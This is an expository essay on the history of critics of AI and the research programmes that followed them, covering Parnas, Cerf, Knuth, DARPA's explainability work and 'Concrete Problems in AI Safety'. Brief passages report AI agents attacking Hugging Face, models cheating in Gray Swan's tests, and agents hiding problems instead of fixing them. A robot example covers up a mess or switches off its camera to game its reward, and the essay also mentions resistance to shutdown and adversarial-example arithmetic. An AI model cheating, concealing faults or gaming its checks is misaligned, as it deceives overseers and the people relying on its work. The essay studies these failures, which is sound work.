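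Andrew Ng, who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered in *Human Compatible* that a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without thinking about what they would breathe. Russell's comparison fits better because it involves a deliberate plan, and AI companies were deliberately trying to build general intelligence.

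### Grady Booch's case against fear

Grady Booch, an IBM engineer who helped create a standard notation for designing software, also signed the letter, but in his 2016 talk *Don't Fear Superintelligent AI* he said that the fears of Musk and Bostrom were misplaced. Like Parnas, Booch was known for his work in software engineering, and he had no more experience running an AI laboratory than Musk did.

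He argued that engineers teach such systems instead of programming every rule, and can teach them values at the same time. Someone building a legal assistant, for example, would teach it a sense of mercy and justice along with a body of law. He thought a machine could threaten humanity only if it controlled the whole world, and nobody was trying to build such a machine. People could also unplug it. He said that worrying about superintelligence distracted people from the social and economic problems that computers were already causing.

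Booch was right about the teaching. Companies now train language models on examples of good conduct, and the best models rarely cheat. But training rewards what the trainers can measure, so a legal assistant might learn to sound merciful to the people who grade it. His advice about unplugging is weaker. Wiener had explained in 1960 that someone must first notice that the machine has gone wrong, and "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" had listed resistance to shutdown as an open problem. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 had nothing like control of the world.

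### Press coverage and researchers' opinions

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Horvitz, examined how New York Times coverage of AI had changed over the 30 years to mid-2016. Fast and Horvitz paid online workers to read paragraphs about AI and record how optimistic each one was and which hopes or fears it expressed. Coverage increased sharply from 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. But fear of losing control of AI had become much more common in recent years, and appeared in more than three times as large a share of AI articles as in the 1980s.

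Musk and the others probably contributed to that increase, since reporters often quoted them. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 1,000 articles in 2015 that featured the institute or its members. But coverage had started to grow five years before Musk's first warning, and neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012. Fast and Horvitz could not tell what the newspaper would have printed if Musk had said nothing.

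The evidence about AI researchers is no clearer. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups of experts what would happen if machines reached human-level intelligence. The mean estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 18% across all respondents and 8% among the 29 leading AI researchers who replied. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that the long-run effect would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The 8% and 5% figures can't show whether opinion changed after the letter, because the questions and the people were different, and one figure is a mean and the other a median.

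Grace's team repeated its survey in later years, which allows a better comparison. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 48% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, while the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. This rise came after the letter but before ChatGPT made the subject famous. The letter may have started a slow change by making safety a normal topic for researchers to study, but the progress of AI itself is at least as good an explanation.

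### Their positions in 2025 and 2026

In March 2023 Musk and Wozniak signed another letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gates did not sign and said a pause would not solve the problems. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

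The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement has more than 134,000 signatures. Wozniak signed, as did Hinton and Bengio, but Musk and Gates are not among the prominent names. The statement is much closer to Joy's relinquishment than to the letter of 2015. It has some of the same weaknesses, because it doesn't say which research would count as developing superintelligence or who would decide when scientists agree.

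Gates has become more worried about what people might do with AI than about the machines themselves. In his annual letter of January 2026, he named two dangers: the use of AI by people who want to do harm, and the loss of jobs. He was especially concerned that a small group might use freely available AI to design a biological weapon, one of Joy's fears in 2000.

Musk has changed course most. He founded his own AI company, xAI, in the same year he signed the call for a pause. When it launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said he thought AI would turn out well, and that he would like to be alive to see it even if it did not. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year or the next. He has argued that an AI built to seek the truth would be safer than its rivals. In Gray Swan's tests that December, Grok 4.7 cheated far more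 often than the best model from OpenAI, which he had helped found and later left.

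## Parnas and Cerf on neural networks, 2017 to 2022

David Parnas and Vint Cerf disagreed about how useful neural networks were, but both warned that people might trust them too much. Both wrote in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. Parnas argued in October 2017 that programs that learn are a form of guesswork, and that engineers should be very reluctant to use them for anything important. In three columns between 2018 and 2022, Cerf, a vice president at Google, praised what neural networks could do and called for more testing. Neither wrote much about machines escaping human control, the fear that Musk and Gates had made famous.

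### Parnas's rule for heuristics

Parnas's objection to neural networks grew out of an older objection to heuristic programs, which rely on rules of thumb. In his column in Communications of the ACM, he recalled an early thesis at Carnegie Mellon that defined a heuristic program as one that "does not always get the right answer". He argued that people can use rules of thumb fairly safely because most will stop if following a rule would mean doing something stupid, whereas a computer will carry on.

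Parnas allowed two exceptions. A heuristic may choose between answers that are all acceptable, such as two equally short routes to the airport. It may also speed up a search that would reach the right answer anyway. For example, a route planner can start with roads that head towards the airport. If it keeps searching until no untried route could be shorter, a bad guess wastes time but does not change the answer. In his 2018 talk, he reduced this to one rule, that heuristics should be used only when the result can be correct even if the heuristic choices are wrong.

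A neural network that decides when a car should brake fails this test, because its guess is used as the final answer. Parnas wrote that such programs can learn from incomplete or biased experience and may fail in unusual situations. Training can also settle on a mediocre solution, like a hiker who always walks uphill and ends up on a foothill instead of the mountain.

Most of Parnas's evidence came from the 1960s. One student had written an AI program that generated parsers, the parts of a compiler that split a program into its components. Allen Newell, a founder of AI, considered it a good thesis, but Robert Floyd, an expert on parsing, thought it was bad because nobody could tell him which programming languages the program could handle, and he could prove that existing mathematical methods handled more. Another student's program answered questions about drawings. When Parnas tried it, he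 made it fail repeatedly, and the supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that it "was not designed for antagonistic users".

These stories are about hand-written programs, so they cannot show how well neural networks worked in 2017. But Floyd's question about which inputs a program can handle also applies to neural networks. Leveson and Neumann both commented on drafts of the column.

### Letters and a blog post

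One reader, Uri Kartoun, suggested an equation for the risk of AI, modelled on the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy might be able to communicate with us. *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, in Communications of the ACM, includes his letter and Parnas's reply that no formula can reliably predict the risk of something nobody has defined. This is a fair objection to a formula for AI in general, but an engineer can count how often a particular brake fails without defining AI.

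The magazine returned to the subject in December 2018, when Ted Lewis and Peter Denning asked how anyone could trust the networks used in medical diagnosis and weapons control. They thought a network was quite reliable on inputs from its training set, but pointed out that critical systems will face situations nobody anticipated. Eponymous Pickle's *Case Against Mission Critical Machine Learning* (2019) reposts part of the exchange.

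Parnas replied in a letter that the danger was not limited to neural networks. Berry (2023), in *Origins of RE for AI*, quotes him as saying that it exists "whenever a program's precise behavior is not known to its developers". Parnas had heard researchers say with apparent pride that their devices sometimes surprised them, and he thought a good engineer would be ashamed. He also admitted that developers of complex software rarely know exactly what it will do. By that standard, much existing software is untrustworthy too, which may be true but doesn't help a hospital choose between a neural network and an older program.

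A contributor to the Communications of the ACM blog held up Parnas as a model for how computer scientists should warn the public, citing his resignation over missile defence. The contributor criticised a petition against autonomous weapons for omitting the risk that they might simply malfunction. The main example was a Google Translate error. In Russian, word endings usually show who does what to whom, so "Aleksey liubit Natashu" means that Aleksey loves Natasha, while "Alekseia liubit Natasha" means that she loves him. Google translated both into the same English sentence. The contributor asked what would happen if a program made this mistake with a diplomatic message about which country had attacked the other.

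### Cerf's columns

Cerf was much more impressed by the results. In his first column, he described how DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and listed medical uses such as recognising eye disease caused by diabetes.

Cerf and Parnas gave opposing examples from air conditioning. Parnas described a study in which an AI program monitored each room and heated or cooled it. The program did worse than a system that engineers had based on a model of how heat and sunlight affected the whole building. Cerf reported that Google had used machine learning to cut the cost of cooling a data centre by 40%. The two results are compatible. Parnas's example shows that a good physical model can beat a crude AI program, but not that it would beat one trained on plenty of data.

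Cerf praised neural networks but warned that they could be "catastrophically wrong". He wanted developers to examine their training data and test networks on a wide range of inputs, and he worried about letting networks make decisions without human intervention.

People had told Cerf that there was no point working on certain hard problems because AI would eventually solve them. Cerf answered in *AI Is Not an Excuse!* that neural networks were "quite brittle" and that ordinary software still needed careful work. He compared the networks' failures to deaths in an insurance table, where the insurer knows roughly how many old men will die next year but not which ones. The comparison leaves out that every copy of a network has the same faults, so a million cars using the same network may all misread the same new road sign on the day it goes up.

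In the column where he proposed "watcher networks", Cerf also discussed networks that evaluate loan applications or help decide on parole. If bank staff have wrongly refused good applicants from one part of a city, a network trained on their decisions will learn to do the same. Testing it against more of the bank's old decisions would not reveal the problem, because the test would count the wrong refusals as correct answers.

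### How invisible changes add up

Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for a picture like Cerf's dog, which a network classifies as a cat after invisible changes. Much of the effect comes from many small changes adding up.

Suppose a simple classifier looks at a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, where each pixel has a brightness x between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Its score is a weighted sum, as in Samuel's checkers program:

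s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "cat". To turn a dog into a cat, an attacker slightly darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and slightly brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score, so none of them cancel out. If every pixel changes by ε, the score falls by:

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Say the picture has a score of 3, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. The absolute weights add up to 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000. A change of 0.004 is about one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and nobody would notice it. But it lowers the score by 0.004 × 1,000 = 4, from 3 to −1, so the classifier now labels the picture "cat".

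Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only 0.004 × 0.1 × √10,000 = 0.04, because about half of them raise it and half lower it. So the maker could test the classifier on thousands of slightly noisy pictures and find nothing wrong.

Cerf imagined each picture as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel, with a flat boundary separating the dogs from the cats. This is accurate for the simple classifier. The dog in the example is only 0.3 units from the boundary, while an all-black picture is 100 units from an all-white one. A neural network is more complicated, but it consists largely of weighted sums, and for very small changes to the picture it often behaves much like a single weighted sum. An attacker can find the most damaging direction with the same kind of calculation that training uses, applied to the pixels instead of the weights.

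Cerf confused adversarial examples with generative adversarial networks. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces fake pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. Each improves by training against the other, until the fakes look convincing. Adversarial examples are inputs that fool an existing classifier, and making them doesn't require a second network. The confusion is understandable, because Ian Goodfellow, whose article Cerf recommended to readers, had done leading work on both subjects.

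The mistake makes little difference to Cerf's advice, but it shows that he was reporting other people's work. Machine-learning researchers had described adversarial examples in 2013, and in 2014 Goodfellow and two colleagues explained them with sums like the one above.

### Parnas's doubts about usefulness

Parnas was wrong about the practical value of neural networks. He wrote in Communications of the ACM that there was "no reason to believe this is a practical way to solve problems" and that conventional programs were generally more efficient. He also said that conventional computers can do anything neural networks can. This is true, since neural networks run on conventional computers, but nobody has written rules that translate languages or describe photographs nearly as well as neural networks do.

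Parnas's forecast was already doubtful in 2017. AlphaGo had won its match the year before, and companies were using neural networks to recognise speech. He had a stronger case when he complained in his talk that AI researchers often did not know about simpler methods. He mentioned a neural network that nobody had compared with least squares, a curve-fitting technique more than 200 years old.

### Easy questions in 2026

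Neural networks are far more capable than when Cerf called them brittle, but the description still fits. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that require the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture.

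On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, fell from 69% on a single try to 19%.

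Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times. If a model had a 3% chance of error on every try, it would get through 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of the families. If it always failed on the same 3% of questions, scattered at random, it would get through 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The actual average of 86% is much closer to the second figure, so the best models' mistakes are mostly repeated failures on particular questions rather than bad luck.

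Those questions are hard to predict. Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any failure had failures on just one question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that had changed, much as Google Translate did with Natasha.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Individual volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try, and nobody tested whether the volunteers would give the same answers again.

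The results also suggest that human oversight, one of Cerf's remedies, is promising, because people and models tend to fail at different things. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors in reading pictures, the kind of question people found easiest. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only from 67% to 70% on vision. A person could catch many of the mistakes with pictures if they kept checking after a long run of correct answers.

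The case for watcher networks is weaker. A second network, like the missile shield's separate groups of satellites, helps much less if it fails in the same cases as the first. Models often fail on the same questions. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while all 18 made only 11 mistakes in 324 attempts at the other three. A watcher would probably help more if it used different evidence, such as readings from a distance sensor instead of camera images.

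Parnas had wanted programs to warn users when a problem was beyond the program's ability, and Cerf hoped that networks could estimate their own uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues had another model read one wrong answer for each question a model had failed, to see whether the answer expressed doubt or offered an alternative. Anthropic's models had done so in 39% of these answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%, so even Anthropic's models usually gave no warning. The researchers did not count how often models hedge when they are right, so it is not clear how reliably a warning indicates a wrong answer.

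### Can anyone state the limits?

In the column, Parnas said that people cannot trust a device unless they know how it works. That is too strong because, as Lederberg had argued in 1976, enough experience with a program can justify relying on it even if nobody understands it. Parnas's demand in the talk was much easier to meet. He said that engineers must know when a device cannot be trusted and must tell its users.

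Daniel Berry, a software engineer at the University of Waterloo, shared Parnas's worries about unpredictable programs but proposed a different remedy. Berry started from a formula that engineers use to connect a program with the world around it:

D, S ⊢ R

For a traffic light, the specification S is that crossing directions never show green at the same time. The assumptions D are that drivers obey the lights and their cars work. The requirement R, that crossing cars do not collide, follows from D and S. An engineer can prove that an ordinary traffic light satisfies S. Berry argued that for an AI system, S has to be a measured claim with a margin of error, such as "finds 99.9% of pedestrians in daylight" for a pedestrian detector.

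Berry said Parnas had an "unrealistic hope of prohibiting AIs altogether", which is unfair, because Parnas's rule allows heuristics that cannot spoil the result. But Berry was right that a measured specification is better than none. When Berry asked an AI student how researchers knew their measurements were good enough, the student said they guessed.

A measured specification gives a failure rate, but Parnas wanted to know the circumstances in which a device fails. A driver can follow a limit such as "Do not use at night." Most of the limits in Kelly and colleagues' results can't be followed this way, because a model may fail on one arrangement of objects and succeed on three others that look equally easy. Parnas's demand for known limits is still reasonable where mistakes are serious, though a failure rate may be enough for a program that sorts holiday photographs. Neural networks still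 mostly fail to meet his demand.

Engineers can sometimes meet the demand for the whole product without meeting it for the neural network inside. Parnas advised them to guarantee correctness with physics and mathematics and use collected data only to improve performance. In a car, that would mean leaving the emergency stop to the radar program. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, likewise start from established principles for risky computer systems and consider how to apply them when part of the system is AI.

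### Parnas, Cerf and Knuth since 2023

Parnas has not changed his mind. In the abstract of his keynote to a software engineering conference in Ottawa, *Regulation of AI and Other Untrustworthy Software* (Parnas, 2025), he wrote that AI software always has been untrustworthy and "always will be". He proposed stricter rules for all critical software, whether or not anyone calls it AI. This is at least consistent, since a lot of ordinary software fails his test too.

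Cerf's views have changed little, although his examples are different. He asked a chatbot to write his obituary and reported in Communications of the ACM that it had made up a considerable amount about his life and work. When Battelle Media asked him in the interview *Vint Cerf* (2024) whether any earlier moment in computing was as significant as the arrival of today's AI, he stressed how important he thought that arrival was. In *Expect significant impact by 2035* (2025), he called language models surprisingly capable but noted that they can produce false statements even when trained on true ones.

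Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has shifted his position further. In April 2023, he had a student put 20 questions to ChatGPT (Knuth 2023). He thought its prose was better than 99% of what people write, but he found plenty of errors. When asked for a sentence made up only of five-letter words, ChatGPT wrote one in which three of the eight words were the wrong length. It was also asked where in Japan the sun would be directly overhead on 4 July, a question Knuth's father had put to Weizenbaum's ELIZA in 1968. ELIZA answered, "Why do you ask?" ChatGPT named Kagoshima, which is impossible because the city lies well north of the tropics. cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai* quotes Knuth's conclusion that this was "studying the task of how to fake it".

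Three years later Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved a problem that Knuth had been working on for several weeks. In a cube of m × m × m points, three one-way arrows lead from each point to its neighbours, and an arrow that leaves one side of the cube comes back in on the opposite side. The task is to divide all the arrows into three round trips, each of which visits every point exactly once. When m is 3, there are 27 points and 81 arrows, so each trip takes 27 steps.

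Knuth's friend Filip Stappers gave Claude the problem. After 31 attempts over about an hour, it found a pattern that worked for the odd sizes it tried, and Stappers checked every odd size from 3 to 101. Claude later got stuck on even sizes and eventually could not run its own test programs properly. Other people solved the even case with help from OpenAI's models. In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) called the result "a dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving" and wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

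Claude's success is consistent with Parnas's rule for heuristics. Nobody had to trust the guesses that led Claude to the pattern, because Knuth proved that the pattern works for every odd size above 1, and Kim Morrison, a mathematician, had a computer check the proof in Lean. If Claude had guessed badly, Stappers would have lost only an hour. The rule is less restrictive than Parnas probably expected, since it permits some of the most impressive things AI has done.

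*AI for software engineering* (Meyer, 2025) recommends a similar arrangement for programming, in which AI writes the code and proof tools check it against a formal specification. Somebody still has to write that specification, which Meyer considers one of the hardest jobs in software engineering.

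## What later research programmes took from them

By October 2017, when Parnas's column on AI appeared, researchers had already started four programmes of work on the problems he described. Engineers at Google had written about the difficulty of maintaining machine-learning systems in 2015. In the summer of 2016, a Pentagon agency asked for AI that could explain its decisions, a group of machine-learning researchers listed practical problems in AI safety, and specialists in formal verification described what it would take to prove properties of systems that learn. These programmes cannot have originated in Parnas's column or in the columns Cerf began to write in 2018. Earlier critics, from Wiener to Joy, could have influenced all four, and the founding documents and their reference lists give some idea of whether they did.

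### Explanations for users

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) is a call for proposals from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon. DARPA thought AI had become hard to explain partly because it had succeeded. Early AI programs reasoned in steps that people could more or less read, so a program could print its steps as an explanation, but these programs were expensive and brittle. Programs built by machine learning worked better but were harder to explain.

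One of DARPA's examples was an intelligence analyst who receives a recommendation from an algorithm and needs to know why it picked out one activity for investigation. The analyst is in nearly the same position as Weizenbaum's officer in 1972, who doubted a bombing target and had no theory to consult. But DARPA did not cite Weizenbaum among the call's 20 references, which cover AI, computer interfaces and the psychology of explanation. The oldest is a 1975 paper on medical reasoning by Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan. Buchanan had worked on Dendral, the chemistry program that Weizenbaum admired. So DARPA traced the subject to AI researchers who took it up within three years of Weizenbaum's article.

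DARPA suggested that researchers could design networks whose internal features are easier to name, use simpler learned models such as short lists of rules, or treat a finished program as a black box and work out an approximate explanation by experiment.

Suppose a network puts a loan applicant's chance of repaying at 62%. An experimenter changes one entry at a time and finds that another $1,000 of income raises the estimate to 65%, while one more missed payment lowers it to 42%. For applicants very like this one, the network behaves roughly like the formula

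p ≈ 0.62 + 0.03a − 0.20b

where a is extra income in thousands of dollars and b is the number of extra missed payments. The applicant now has something to dispute. If the bank recorded a missed payment by mistake, removing it should raise the estimate to about 82%. But the formula describes only the network's behaviour near this applicant. For someone with $20,000 more income it gives a 122% chance of repaying, so nobody should mistake it for the way the network actually works.

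The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe 11 teams that built systems and another that studied the psychology of explanation. The plan was to compare people given full explanations, partial explanations or none, and people using an ordinary system that could not explain itself. The evaluators would then measure whether users liked the explanations, understood the system, did their task better and trusted the system when they should. Measuring these separately makes sense because a fluent explanation can please people without improving their decisions.

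*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) dates the programme's design to 2015, the year of the open letter that Musk and Wozniak signed. The dates are consistent with the link Open Philanthropy suspected between the letter and the programme, but the programme's call for proposals does not cite the letter, and nobody has documented a connection.

Researchers have since made progress by looking inside networks, but a November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues found that understanding of models still lagged behind what they could do.

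### The upkeep of learned programs

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) opens with a complaint that most programmers would recognise, that a learned program is quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to keep working for years. The paper uses the term "technical debt", which the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 as a metaphor for the extra work that working fast creates later.

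Their main point was that machine learning breaks down the boundaries between parts of a program. They summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, suppose a program learns to estimate the temperature of a warehouse from two thermometers, x₁ and x₂, and the first always reads two degrees too high. Training might produce this rule:

T = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1

At 20 degrees the thermometers read 22 and 20, and the program correctly calculates 11 + 10 − 1 = 20. After a technician repairs the first thermometer, both read 20, and the result falls to 10 + 10 − 1 = 19. The repair has caused an error in the program's output, although no line of code refers to the faulty thermometer.

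Sculley and colleagues estimated that machine learning might make up at most 5% of the code in a mature system, with the rest mostly moving data in and out. Code from abandoned experiments also piles up, and they illustrated the danger with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. They recommended removing inputs that add little, limiting how many actions a system can take before someone investigates, and checking that its predictions still match what happens.

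Weizenbaum had complained about the same kind of patchwork, but the paper cites neither him nor anyone else from the seven cases. When it praises strong boundaries between modules, it cites a 1999 book by the programmer Martin Fowler. Parnas had already argued in 1972 that each module should hide a design decision from all the others, and programmers have learned this principle from textbooks ever since. So Parnas probably influenced the Google engineers through his work on ordinary software, not his criticism of AI. Reference lists often miss this kind of influence because people rarely cite an idea that everyone in their profession learns as a student.

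All ten authors worked at Google, as did Cerf. But Cerf's first column on neural networks appeared three years after the paper, so if they discussed the subject, he could just as easily have got the ideas from them.

Building programs takes even less work now that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code. It is unclear whether maintaining them also takes less work.

### Accidents in machine learning

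Six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) to make AI safety something that could be tested on existing systems. The paper defined an accident as unintended harm from a poorly designed AI system, and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of problem.

The robot might knock over a vase that is in its way. It might cover a mess with something it cannot see through, so that it no longer detects the mess. It cannot ask people about every object it might throw away, so it may have to guess. While trying out new ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Behaviour it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

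Suppose an office robot earns 20 points for delivering a box and loses a point for each step. The direct route takes 10 steps and breaks a vase, while a detour takes 14 and does not. The robot scores 10 for the direct route and 6 for the detour, so it breaks the vase. A designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many other things to list. Amodei and colleagues therefore discussed penalising change in general. With a penalty of 5 for every object other than the box that ends up different, the direct route scores 5 and the detour still scores 6, so the robot takes the detour.

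If the penalty depends on how the room looked at the start, the robot also loses 5 points whenever a person moves a chair, so it has a reason to put the chair back or get in the person's way. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But Amodei and colleagues pointed out that suddenly doing nothing can be harmful if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

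Other researchers built tests of this kind. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one from the AI Safety Gridworlds set, in which a program must get from one place to another without irreversibly changing its simulated surroundings.

None of the 170 works that Amodei and colleagues cite is by anyone from the seven cases. They do cite the 2015 open letter, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and an early version of the Google engineers' paper, the last in support of the idea that a learned program should come with a contract stating when it will work. Wiener's work reached them indirectly, through the paper by Russell and three colleagues that opens with his sentence about purpose. One of their suggestions for avoiding side effects comes from that paper.

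Two of the six researchers who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had ties to Musk. Paul Christiano had a grant from a Future of Life Institute programme that Musk mostly funded, and another worked at OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found. But Amodei and his colleagues avoided the kind of warning that had raised the grant money. They thought that talk of superintelligent machines was unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation.

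Researchers can now count how often real agents hide a problem instead of fixing it. In Gray Swan's tests of December 2026, the best models did this far less often than the worst, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem.

### Proofs about systems that learn

Of the four programmes, only formal verification already had a mature method. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked why that method was so hard to apply to AI. A verifier needs a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E) and a required property (Φ). It then reports whether S has property Φ in E and, if not, usually gives an example of the failure.

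For a self-driving car, all three inputs are a problem. Nobody can list everything that might happen in rush-hour traffic, the car's neural network is very large and changes when engineers retrain it, and nobody can write a formal definition of a pedestrian. Seshia and colleagues dealt with the last difficulty by setting a requirement for the whole car, "keep a minimum distance from any object", which does not mention the network. They also wanted the car to check its assumptions as it drives. If proof in advance was impossible, a simple, verified backup could take over from the more complicated program when something went wrong.

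This is close to Parnas's advice to base guarantees on physics and mathematics and use learning only to improve performance. But for the backup, Seshia and colleagues cited a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Russell and colleagues had also recommended building AI systems from separate components, so that engineers could combine guarantees about each one. Seshia and colleagues cited the open letter those recommendations belonged to, but cited nobody from the seven cases by name. The National Science Foundation and a research centre with some DARPA funding each paid for part of their work.

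In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a similar method for much more capable systems. They argued that testing cannot be enough for such systems, partly because a system might recognise a test and behave differently. In their design, a "world model" describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier lets through only the outputs it can show to be safe. They hoped that the world model might be simpler than the AI, as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

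A guarantee of this kind fails if the world model is wrong, as it would have been for a missile shield facing unknown decoys. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest looking for signs of error while the system runs and switching to a trustworthy backup. That could work for a power station, but in Parnas's example there would have been no time to notice the error and nothing safe to switch to.

Three of the outside technologists appear in these references. Wiener and Joy are in a list of "prominent AI experts" who feared that advanced AI might threaten humanity, and Leveson's 2012 book is one of several suggested introductions to safety engineering. These citations are weak evidence of influence, because the list also includes the novelists Samuel Butler and Isaac Asimov, and the argument would be the same without any of the citations.

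In the paper's acknowledgements, four authors say they discovered at the British government's AI summit at Bletchley how similar their plans were, and they call this a "key causal factor" in the paper. Dalrymple also thanks Eric Drexler for the idea of dividing an AI system into parts that specify a problem, solve it and check the answer. On this point the programme took more from Drexler than from Joy, who had rejected Drexler's technical defences against self-copying machines.

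The verifier has improved fastest, as the Lean and Mathlib communities showed when they certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But a better proof checker does not provide a world model of a city street or a definition of harm.

### Citations, money and dates

The table compares the five founding documents. The fourth column lists only people and events from the seven cases.

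| Document | Problem | Method | Cites | Who paid | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DARPA | Users cannot tell why a program made a decision | Explainable models, tested on users | Nobody | The Pentagon | 44 years after Weizenbaum's article, one year before Parnas's column |
| Sculley and colleagues | Learned programs are expensive to maintain | Fewer inputs, clearer boundaries, monitoring | Nobody | Google, as employer | 30 years after Parnas's essays, two years before his column |
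| Amodei and colleagues | Learned programs cause accidents | Experiments on five problems | The 2015 letter | Employers, plus a Future of Life Institute grant | 56 years after Wiener's article, one year after the letter |
| Seshia and colleagues | Proofs are hard to apply to systems that learn | Requirements for the whole system, checks while it runs | The 2015 letter | Mostly US public research money | 31 years after Parnas's essays, one year before his column |
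| Dalrymple and colleagues | Tests cannot guarantee that advanced AI is safe | World model, specification and verifier | Wiener, Joy and Leveson, at least | Employers, including a British government research agency | After all seven cases |

Parnas's column and Cerf's columns appeared too late to be sources for the first four documents. The older warnings appeared early enough, but in the 30 to 56 years between them and the documents, other people could have had the same idea independently. The 2015 letter is the only item that two of the documents cite and that came shortly before them, and AI researchers wrote it.

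### One robot, three experiments

The programmes also inherited different ideas of what counts as a fault. Suppose the robot that covers up messes earns one point for every minute its camera sees no mess, and someone spills coffee at the start of an hour-long shift. Mopping takes 15 minutes and would score 45 points, while pulling a rug over the puddle takes one minute and would score 59. The robot covers the puddle, and someone later slips on the rug.

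A software engineer would notice that nobody had written down the requirement for the robot, which might be "the floor must be dry within 20 minutes of a spill". The engineer would then pour coffee in 50 places, some near rugs, and return after 20 minutes with a moisture meter. If the robot failed near the rugs, the engineer would modify the robot and repeat the test.

A safety engineer would start from the hazard, a wet floor that people walk on, and look at everyone who might have prevented the fall. The caretaker had stopped checking the room because the robot always reported that it was clean. The engineer could test this by soaking a rug, letting the robot send its usual report, and timing how long it takes anyone to notice. The engineer could then repeat the trial without changing the robot, but with a rule that the caretaker must inspect the floor at noon.

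A researcher who worries about wrong goals would say that the robot had done exactly what it was rewarded for, and would change the reward to see what it learns next. A penalty of 20 for moving a rug cuts the score for hiding the coffee to 39, so mopping scores higher than hiding it. But switching off the camera would score 60, so the researcher would train more and less capable versions of the robot to see which of them learn to do that.

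The first experiment is the cheapest and would have prevented this accident, but it covers only the faults someone thinks to test for. A robot that has learned to leave rugs alone could pass all 50 trials and still switch off its camera the following week. The second experiment protects people even if nobody understands the robot, as long as the caretaker keeps checking. Only the third is designed to find new tricks, though those that appear in a simple simulation may not be the ones that matter in a real office.

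Amodei and colleagues classified accidents by the stage of the design at which something went wrong, so their scheme has no obvious place for the caretaker. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of their five problems with a real case each and looks for aspects of those cases that such schemes handle badly. Carlucci and colleagues fill part of this gap in their hazard analyses of AI companies by asking who has the job of stopping the system.

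Shared vocabulary can be a misleading sign of influence. Accidents are a main subject of both Leveson's work and the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but she uses the word for failures of a whole organisation, while the paper uses it mainly for mistakes in designing or training a program.

### Did the outsiders matter?

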